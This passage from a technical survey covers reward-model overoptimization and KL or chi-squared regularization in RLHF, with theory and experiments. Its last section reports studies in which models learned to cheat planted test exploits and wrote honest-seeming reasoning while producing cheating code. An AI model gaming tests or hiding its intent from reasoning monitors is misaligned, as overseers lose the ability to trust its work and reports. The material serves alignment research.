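Mroueh proves this limit and points out that no algorithm can exceed it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a version that also depends on the amount of preference data. When the reward is normally distributed, the tilted policy reaches the limit exactly.

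A reward whose range has width B is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2, so the gain is at most B√(K/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the limit in this form. In the flattery example with β = 0.5, K is 0.328 nats, the limit is 0.405, and the actual gain is 0.381.

The σ in the limit can differ from the reward's standard deviation. In the four-response example, the reward's variance starts at 0.50. Using that for σ² would give a limit of 0.74 at K = 0.55, but the tilted policy at that distance gains 0.92. The exploit's score of 4 is too far above the others for the variance to reflect its risk.

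The same proof also bounds losses in true value, which is the best argument for limiting K. If V lies between 0 and 1, a policy K nats from the reference policy can't lower V's average by more than √(K/2), whatever the proxy rewards. At 0.02 nats, the largest possible loss is 0.1. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, the whole range of V, so it gives no protection at the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues targeted.

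Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the limit with an exact formula for the tilted policy. It follows from the equation behind DPO, R = β ln(p/q) + β ln Z. Averaging R under the tilted policy p and subtracting its average under the reference policy q gives

gain in E[R] = β × [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

In the flattery example, the two divergences are 0.328 and 0.434 nats, and half their sum is 0.381, as it should be. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their result disproves the square-root relation. It does disprove it as a general law, but the relation still holds when the reward is normally distributed, because both divergences then equal λ²σ²/2 and the formula reduces to σ√(2K).

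Their theory also covers a proxy that differs from the reward used for evaluation. The gain in either reward equals its covariance with exp(R/β)/Z under the reference policy. A designer can therefore use scored samples to estimate the whole trade-off between reward and KL distance before training. At low β, the exponential gives most of the weight to a few top-scoring samples, so the estimate depends on whether the samples include a rare exploit.

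In a comparison of methods with this optimum, best-of-n came close, while two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. Two policies with equal K can therefore differ substantially in how strongly they select for the proxy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) explains the success of best-of-n by proving that, in a simplified setting, it approaches the optimal KL-constrained policy as responses grow longer and n grows with them.

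None of this yet involves a flaw in the proxy. As shown earlier, an independent error slows the rise in true value but never reverses it. If V is normal with variance 1 and the error is normal with variance s², then

gain in E[V] = √(2K)/√(1 + s²)

With s² = 1, the gain at any K is 71 percent of what a perfect proxy would give. If all proxies were like this, K would be a good measure of progress and there would be no overoptimization.

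### Heavy tails

The limit σ√(2K) fails completely if extreme scores are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose the proxy's error under the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses on average.

Now move a probability of 0.001 onto those responses and scale down the rest to make room. The average error rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. The KL distance is

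K = 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.020 nats

The mean of a sub-Gaussian error with σ = 1 could have risen by at most 0.2 for the same KL distance. Going further into the heavy tail takes even less KL distance. Putting a probability of one in a million on errors above a billion also raises the mean by at least 1,000, with a KL distance of less than 0.00003 nats.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite average, then for any reward target, however high, and any KL distance, however small, some policy reaches the target within that distance. They extend the proof to language models, which choose one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite for every β, so there is no tilted policy and the training objective has no maximum.

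The policies in the theorem are more useless than harmful. At a KL distance of 0.02 nats, a true value between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 0.1, so the enormous proxy reward is nearly all error. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization yields no gain in true value. The theorem is more alarming if true value has a heavy lower tail, because by the same arithmetic a policy could then cause a disaster in one of every thousand responses at a tiny KL distance.

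A cap on K doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. With K fixed, the exploits can become more extreme if they become rarer or if ordinary quality slips back toward that of the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues argue that once the proxy reward is large, lowering ordinary quality sacrifices much less reward. They therefore think true value is likely to end up near where it started.

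They get a similar result for selection by threshold, where K is ln(1/q). Suppose true value is normal with variance 1 and selection keeps the top ten-thousandth of responses by proxy reward, so K is 9.2 nats whatever the error distribution. The average true value rises by 2.8 if the error is independent and normal with variance 1, but by only about 0.02 with the heavy-tailed error above. In the heavy-tailed case, a response that scores 100 almost certainly got that score because of one huge error, so the score is weak evidence of its quality.

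Whether this matters in practice depends on real reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

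Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored about 2.2, but the Llama model would produce it with a probability of roughly e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a policy can reach extreme scores with little KL divergence.

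The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and two open models can't represent every later reward. Still, the theorem doesn't apply to bounded rewards or to any reward with light enough tails, and a score is easy to bound, for example by capping it at 10. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can introduce a new error when large values are real, as with a stock-trading agent whose reward would no longer reflect huge gains or losses.

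A bounded reward can still lead to overoptimization. In the four-response example, the policy ends up putting most of its probability on the exploit, even though the exploit scores only 4. Bounding the reward prevents the failure the theorem identifies, but a KL penalty can also fail in other ways.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If true value has no upper bound and the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, then true value grows without limit as β falls. The tails must fall faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's do, or the tilted policy no longer exists once β falls below some positive value. Because the error is independent, tilting acts on it and on true value separately.

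Independence is the assumption that is hard to satisfy, and light tails aren't enough without it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The proxy is correct on average at every value of V. But very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses, because only those have noisy scores, so the average true value falls back to zero as selection gets stronger. A reward model that is accurate on clearly good and clearly bad answers but unreliable on the ones in between would behave like this. Kwa and colleagues think that a dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

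### Chi-squared divergence

KL distance increases slowly when a policy makes a rare response common. If a response becomes 100 times as common, each use of it adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the average that defines K. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ² = E[p(y)/q(y)] − 1

where the average is over the trained policy's responses. The same response now adds 99. The heavy-tailed shift that took 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

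For best-of-n, Mroueh gives an upper bound on the chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds only 2.3 nats to K but raises the chi-squared bound from 49 to 499. In this case, the bound reflects the number of trials, which Yudkowsky's reader said was missing.

Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to say when a proxy can still be trusted. They require a proxy to have a positive correlation ρ with true value under the reference policy, which excludes rewards that no one would call a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy makes true value lower than it was under the reference policy, so a disappointing improvement does not count.

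One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because commutes are usually shorter when traffic moves faster. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the highway's on-ramps, so cars already on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Their main theorem gives the least that true value can change, for a given change in the proxy. Write ΔV and ΔR for the changes in the two averages, and σ_V and σ_R for the standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

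ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) × [ΔR/σ_R − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

For a short proof, we measure V and R in standard deviations from their starting averages, so that R equals ρV plus an error with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of any quantity by more than √χ² times its starting standard deviation. The average error can therefore rise by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and any rise in the average of R beyond that must come from a rise in true value.

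This theorem needs only the variance of the error under the reference policy, whereas the KL limit needs an assumption about the error's whole tail. If the variance is infinite, as in the 1/t² example, the theorem gives no guarantee either.

The four-response example shows how much the choice of divergence can matter. Its correlation is 0.63. The last column of the table lists the lowest average true value the theorem allows.

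| Policy | K (nats) | χ² | E[R] | E[V] | Lowest E[V] allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Tilted, λ = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Tilted, λ = 1.27 | 1.10 | 10.4 | 2.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.10 | 3.6 | 1.84 | 1.27 | 0.79 |

The last two policies use the same proxy and are equally far from the reference policy in KL distance, but best-of-10 nearly doubles true value while the tilted policy loses most of it. Best-of-10 depends only on the order of the scores, so the exploit gains nothing from scoring 4 instead of 2.1. The tilted policy multiplies the exploit's probability by exp(4λ). The two policies differ in chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, and the theorem guarantees that best-of-10 is an improvement.

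A lower K isn't safer here, either. Tilting just enough to match best-of-10's proxy reward of 1.84 takes about 0.77 nats, and true value is then only 0.40. The tilted policy is optimal because it gets more proxy reward per nat, but it does so here by relying more on the exploit. Best-of-n also fails when n is larger. With 100 draws, it returns the exploit 63 percent of the time, and true value falls to −0.54.

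Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a training objective, the proxy reward minus σ_R√(1 − ρ²) × √χ². The coefficient comes from the proxy's accuracy, so the theorem gives more guidance for setting it than the theory behind the KL penalty gives for setting β. But the designer still has to estimate ρ, and the estimate will be too high if their sample misses a rare exploit.

The experiments also changed what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies take in each situation, while an occupancy penalty compares how often the policies reach each situation, or each combination of situation and action. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives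 a single response.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and the chatbot's "true" reward comes from a larger reward model.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
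| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | – |
| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |

Each of the penalties prevents the collapse that occurs without one. For glucose, the choice of what to compare mattered far more than the choice of divergence. The chatbot improved slightly more with chi-squared than with KL, but the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs. So these experiments give only weak evidence that chi-squared is better for training chatbots. They give stronger evidence against penalizing only the actions of an agent that works over many steps.

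Picking the best coefficient also required the true reward, which a designer normally lacks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that any such penalty can get close to the best possible true reward only if the reference policy or the proxy is good.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at chi-squared divergence by studying a different problem, the limited data used to train a reward model. The model learns from people's comparisons of responses from the reference policy, so it is most accurate on responses that the reference policy gives often. If its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is 0.1, then by Cauchy–Schwarz again, its average error on a new policy's responses is at most 0.1 × √(1 + χ²), which is 1 when the chi-squared divergence is 99. Bounding K alone does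 not give such a guarantee, because a policy can have a small K and still put noticeable probability on responses that the data hardly covers.

χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing ln(p/q) with p/q + ln(p/q), which amounts to penalizing both chi-squared and KL divergence. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, training with a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. With the combined penalty, the maximum is around 11, up to a constant factor. Training can still make a response with an overestimated reward more common, but the limit on the increase is much lower.

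Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, given enough comparisons. The guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent. They also construct a case in which DPO fails for every β, because each value either permits overoptimization or keeps the policy too close to the reference. The best coefficient for χPO depends on quantities that the designer doesn't know, though Huang and colleagues give a setting that requires less knowledge but has a weaker guarantee.

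The theorem assumes that people's comparisons reflect the true reward, so more data would eventually correct the model. That assumption fits a reward model that has seen too few examples of legal advice, but not one whose labelers consistently preferred flattery, because more comparisons would only teach the model that preference more accurately.

Other divergences also penalize large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tests Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL. With heavy-tailed proxies, true reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, while higher-order Rényi divergences gave a steadier relation between proxy and true reward. Aminian and colleagues instead modify best-of-n to choose among the n draws at random, with higher-scoring draws more likely to be chosen.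 This reduces overoptimization most when the proxy is poor.

### Which behaviors changed

Divergences of this kind do not depend on the content of the responses. In the earlier example, a policy that switched entirely to French would have a chi-squared divergence of 99. That would alarm a designer who used the divergence as a gauge, even though the quality of the policy's answers had not changed.

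The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a model asked about a medicine recommends 5 milligrams half the time and 50 milligrams the other half, and only the first is safe. Raising the probability of either dose to 88.1 percent moves the policy 0.328 nats from the reference. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the tilted policy's formula to show that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, the proxy alone determines which becomes more common. The penalty offers no protection if the proxy ranks them wrongly. A lower slope makes the wrong output less frequent, but it remains more frequent than the right one.

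KL distance does at least describe behavior. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares a KL limit with a limit on how many edits a designer may make to a model's prompt. A short edit can change the model's responses a great deal, and only testing can show how much. A KL limit constrains the responses directly, as long as the estimate of K is accurate.

The same paper observes that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty. In the four-response example, a filter that blocked the exploit would move the policy only 0.01 nats, since the reference policy rarely uses it. The proxy equals the true value for every remaining response, so the designer could then optimize it without limit. A policy that gave only good answers would be 2.4 nats from the original reference policy and have an average true value of 2. Without the filter, tilting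 the policy toward the proxy until K reached the same 2.4 nats would give an average true value of about −0.7.

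## Controlled experiments on KL distance and the KL coefficient

In the four-response example, the true value of every response is known. In a real training run, someone has to judge the responses, and measuring true value throughout the run takes a great many human judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges, and many later experiments on KL distance copy their design.

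### A stand-in for true value

Gao and colleagues used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward, as a stand-in for the true value V. OpenAI had trained this model on human comparisons. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Each smaller model was a proxy whose errors they could measure. They then optimized a language model, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, against the proxy using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

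One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answers a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as the number of draws grew.

| Draws | Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

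For a single question the gold reward jumps around like this. Averaged over many prompts, it rises and then falls along a smooth curve. With d standing for √K, two formulas fit the gain in gold reward over the starting policy:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − s × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − s × ln d)

The values of a and s depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, a sets the early rise and s sets how soon the decline comes. The early rise is proportional to √K, like the limit σ√(2K). Gao and colleagues warn that the formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite.

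The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2s) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the K. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/s − 1) and returns to zero at e times that d, or about 7.4 times the K. If the gold reward peaked at 3 nats under both methods, best-of-n would lose all its gains by 12 nats and reinforcement learning by about 22.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the outcome well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the earlier results.

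Larger proxies could be optimized further before the true reward began to fall. Both coefficients in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every proxy and only s fell as the proxy grew, so the peak came at a larger KL distance. More labels also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved results, while training four times on the same labels did not.

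Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. But both peaked at nearly the same K, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was about the same. So for a given proxy and method, K reliably indicated how close a policy was to overoptimization.

### The same distance by different routes

A KL limit found with one method does not apply to another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to reach peak performance and to decline from it. Best-of-n only picks among n responses sampled from the reference policy, so K grows roughly with ln n. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a penalty K grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. A designer who used best-of-n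 results to set a KL limit for reinforcement learning would stop training much too early.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms." Some changes, like the switch to French described earlier, add KL distance without affecting either reward, while a well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding very few nats.

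They suggest the proxy reward as another gauge, since both methods try to raise it. The two methods looked much more alike, though not identical, when plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold rewards early on but reached a higher peak.

### A price or a stopping rule

Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all but one group of experiments. In that group, they varied β using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with a penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against K as runs without one but converged earlier, so the penalty acted like early stopping.

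The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given K, as expected from the algebra of the tilted policy, but the gold reward did not rise with it, so the extra proxy reward was error. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, and they could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

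The finding is compatible with viewing KL regularization as a contract. In the simplest linear contract, the slope determines how much effort the agent makes but not what kind, so changing the slope moves the agent along a fixed curve. If β only moves the policy along such a curve, a designer can get the same policy by setting β to zero and stopping training at the right moment, and convenience is the only reason to use a penalty.

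Later sweeps over β were no more encouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning first, using coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, the policies hacked the reward in similar ways at every setting. A large enough β would prevent this by keeping the policy at the reference policy, so even 0.1 was too small.

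*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) swept β for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. Higher values kept K low but reduced exploration. The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, limits updates where the reward model is unreliable, and it reached the highest peak gold reward at a moderate K. The paper attributes this to SignCert-PO controlling the direction in which a policy moves, while a KL penalty controls how far it moves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the same limitation of KL penalties for models trained against an automatic checker.

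One experiment suggests that the curve of gold reward against K is not fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, in which the designer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one and continues training with the same β. Each completed round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again, so after i rounds the policy is the original reference tilted by exp(iR/β). Keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i gives the same optimum.

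In practice, the resets worked better than either a low β from the start or a β that fell on that schedule. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model had already proved accurate. Training for more steps before each reset also improved the gold reward at a given KL distance. Two procedures with the same optimal policy therefore produced different results, because real training runs stop before reaching the optimum and their results depend on the path they took.

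### Without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization also occurs in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which differ in their loss functions. They tried seven values of β and, in place of a gold reward, measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

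As K grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a low β often peaked after a quarter of the training data, then got worse as K continued to rise. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in K, but a quadratic in √K, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fit about as well as theirs.

Policy size mattered more here than it had with a separate reward model. At the same β, the smallest model moved much farther from its reference policy and overoptimized almost at once, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no overoptimization. This is likely because a policy trained this way also serves as its own reward model, so using a smaller policy also means using a smaller proxy reward model.

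In these experiments a lower β generally led to a higher K, but the DPO loss does not determine K. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where the only data are two comparisons between the first and second, and each wins once. The loss then depends only on the ratio between those two responses' probabilities. If all three responses start out equally likely, then at any β the loss is the same for the reference policy (0 nats), a policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two (0.41 nats), and a policy that puts nearly everything on the third, which was never judged, and splits the rest evenly (about 1.1 nats).

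In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. Larger datasets have the same gap, because they also cover a tiny share of possible responses. Correcting for these models' tendency to write long answers changed the trade-off between K and win rate but did not stop the decline.

### How many nats the data can support

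If the problem comes from responses that the data don't cover, more data should allow a larger KL distance, and Aouad and colleagues calculate how much larger. In their model, the designer has M comparisons, the true values of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction φ of the responses relevant.

Those comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2φM are relevant to a given prompt. She knows nothing about the others and can expect only an average value from them. At best, then, she can find the most valuable of about 2φM draws. The best of m draws from a bell curve beats the average by at most σ√(2 ln m) in expectation. Combining this with the limit σ√(2K) gives

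gain in E[V] ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2φM)})

No way of training a proxy can beat this limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of it when K and M are large. The construction compares every pair among √(2M) responses, and it still works if the labels are noisy.

Once K exceeds the logarithm on the right, moving further from the reference policy can't raise the limit. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 nats, and multiplying it by 500 adds about 6.2. The size of the budget is harder to calculate because it depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, described by φ, which a designer can't easily measure. If φ were 1 percent, 600 comparisons would support a budget of 2.6 nats and 300,000 would support 8.7.

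The best slope, λ, changes even more slowly. When rewards follow a bell curve, λ is proportional to √K, so going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons in this example would justify a λ only 84 percent higher, or a β about 46 percent lower. Contract theory also recommends a steeper slope when the measure is more accurate, and this calculation adds how quickly the slope should rise with the number of comparisons.

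Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each prompt and formed 300 pairs from them. By adding prompts, up to 1,000, they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to as many as 300,000. They tested the proxies on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, using either best-of-n or the tilted policy, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled responses. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any setting.

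Those peaks closely followed a straight line in √(log M). The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that the line explains.

| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

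Exact labels always marked the response with the higher gold reward as the winner, while noisy labels did so with a probability that depended on the gap in gold reward. The noise changed about a third of the labels. The fits were slightly worse with noisy labels but followed the same pattern.

Growth in proportion to M or √M fit much worse, with R² of 0.571 and 0.803 for the smallest proxy with exact labels. Log M and √(log M) fit about equally well. Log M had an R² of 0.990 in that case and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the same proxy had noisy labels. The two are hard to distinguish because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range √(log M) is almost linear in log M. With exact labels, however, √(log M) fit better for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies by a statistically significant margin. The experiment is strong evidence that returns to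 data are roughly logarithmic and weaker evidence for the square root.

These fits test the height of the peak, whereas the advice about KL budgets concerns its location and comes from the theory. The theory also predicts that true value levels off instead of falling. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of true value given the comparisons, so on average its score is right and optimizing it further never does harm. Overoptimization requires a worse proxy, which a trained network usually is. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies, and their results for the tilted policy describe an ideal that reinforcement learning may not reach.

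A designer can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues use their fitted curve to estimate the benefit of splitting a given d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If a and s stay the same at every stage and the distances d add up, splitting increases the gain in gold reward by s × d × ln k. At the d where a single stage would peak, its gain is s × d, so two stages would yield 69 percent more. They derived this from the formula and did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

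### Stopping at the peak

A designer who has both proxy and true scores for a sample of responses can look directly for the setting at which true value stops rising. HedgeTune, the algorithm in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, solves for this setting in methods that choose among several draws. One such method is soft best-of-n, which chooses among n draws with probabilities proportional to exp(λR). Its best λ is the one at which the covariance between true value and the proxy's ranking reaches zero. This is the earlier rule for λ when KL distance itself does the designer no harm.

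The search is easy if true value has only one peak. The paper offers a theorem that, for any bounded true value, the average true value under best-of-n and similar methods changes direction at most once. The theorem is too general. Suppose a response is worth 1 if it ranks between the 50th and 95th percentiles by proxy reward or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. The average true value rises from 0.45 with one draw to 0.74 with five, falls to 0.02 with 100, and rises to nearly 1 with 100,000. The conclusion does hold if true value itself changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases. The riddle suggests that individual prompts may not satisfy that condition, although averages over many prompts often appear to.

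In a synthetic test, the proxy agreed with the true reward except among the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true one. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a second test, the gold model was trained on human preferences, and the 44-million-parameter proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. When the gold reward rose and then fell, tuning λ found the peak. Some proxies disagreed with the gold model from the start, and for those the best λ was zero, which corresponds to a fixed wage.

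The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses, one plus a Poisson variable, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL distance is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same average reward. A designer can therefore use it to try many values of λ without retraining a model for each. But she needs true scores to choose among them, and if those scores come from a larger reward model, she has only found the λ that maximizes that model's score.

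### The gold model's own mistakes

The answer to the riddle is a sponge. The proxy scored that answer highest among ten draws, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 30,000 draws, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model scored that 0.55. The pothole therefore has the best gold score in the table, though a person who knows the riddle would not consider it the best answer.

A gold model is itself a proxy for human judgment, so these experiments can't measure the gap between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design. Errors that the gold model shares with the proxies are especially hard to detect. If both overrate confident nonsense, a policy that learns to produce it appears to improve on both scores. Gao and colleagues' models all belonged to the GPT-3 family, which makes shared errors more likely. Aouad and colleagues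 made them less likely by using a Llama model to judge proxies from the Qwen family, although models from different developers may still learn similar biases from similar text.

Using an AI judge does not avoid the problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that AI feedback passes on the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. The DPO experiments used GPT-4 as a judge, so their win rates may reflect such biases too.

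The design is therefore more useful for showing how true value varies with K than for choosing how many nats to allow. True value could peak at a smaller K than the gold model's score does if the gold and proxy reward models share errors. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for policies that can.

### Planted exploits

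In coding tasks, experimenters can plant an exploit and count how often the policy uses it, so they don't need a gold model to detect that kind of hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems whose tests the models could cheat in three ways. The instructions described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. They set the KL coefficient β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. All four models learned to cheat at most of these values, though in one run the model later stopped.

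This is unsurprising because the penalty was small relative to the reward. Passing the tests earned 4 points. Even if a model's reference policy had used an exploit only once in a billion responses, using it every time would add 20.7 nats of KL distance, a penalty of 0.41 points at β = 0.02. Training methods of this type usually rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, but with a pass-or-fail reward that still leaves a gap of at least 2 between passing and failing. On the original scale, β would have had to exceed about 0.19 for the penalty to outweigh the reward for an exploit that rare. These exploits were probably much less rare, since the instructions described them.

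The penalty did affect the reasoning that these models write before their code, which a human or another model can read to check for cheating. In a follow-up from June 2026, *Preliminary investigation*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with β at 0.02 and with no penalty, using three random seeds for each. The model learned to cheat in both cases, but with the penalty it more often described an honest attempt in its reasoning and then wrote code that cheated. A Qwen model of similar size often did this without a penalty and nearly every time with one.

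The clerk's rule for choosing probabilities suggests why reasoning and code did not match in some runs. The tests score only the code. If a model can find the exploit without writing out a plan, changing its reasoning increases the KL penalty without increasing the reward, so the reasoning stays close to the reference policy and only the code changes. Consistent with this, KL divergence on the reasoning was much lower in those runs than in the others.

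Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatch. Deducting half a point for mismatched reasoning made the reasoning match the code, but Golechha and colleagues worry that training on such a score could make reasoning less trustworthy in other ways. They also found that models whose cheating was explicit in their reasoning misbehaved more on separate tests. Lowering β to make cheating easier to spot might therefore produce a model that misbehaves more widely.

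A heavier penalty can do harm even when it works as intended. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies automatic checkers that accept some wrong answers along with the right ones. Both kinds get the same score, so the tilted policy keeps the reference policy's ratio of right answers to accepted wrong ones. In one setting, training without a penalty had produced a better ratio, because what the model learned on some prompts reduced hacking on others. Raising β to 0.3 restored the reference ratio and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. In other settings, training spread the exploits from prompt to prompt until they displaced the correct answers, so the reference ratio would have been better. The best β depends on which of these happens, and that cannot be determined from the proxy reward.

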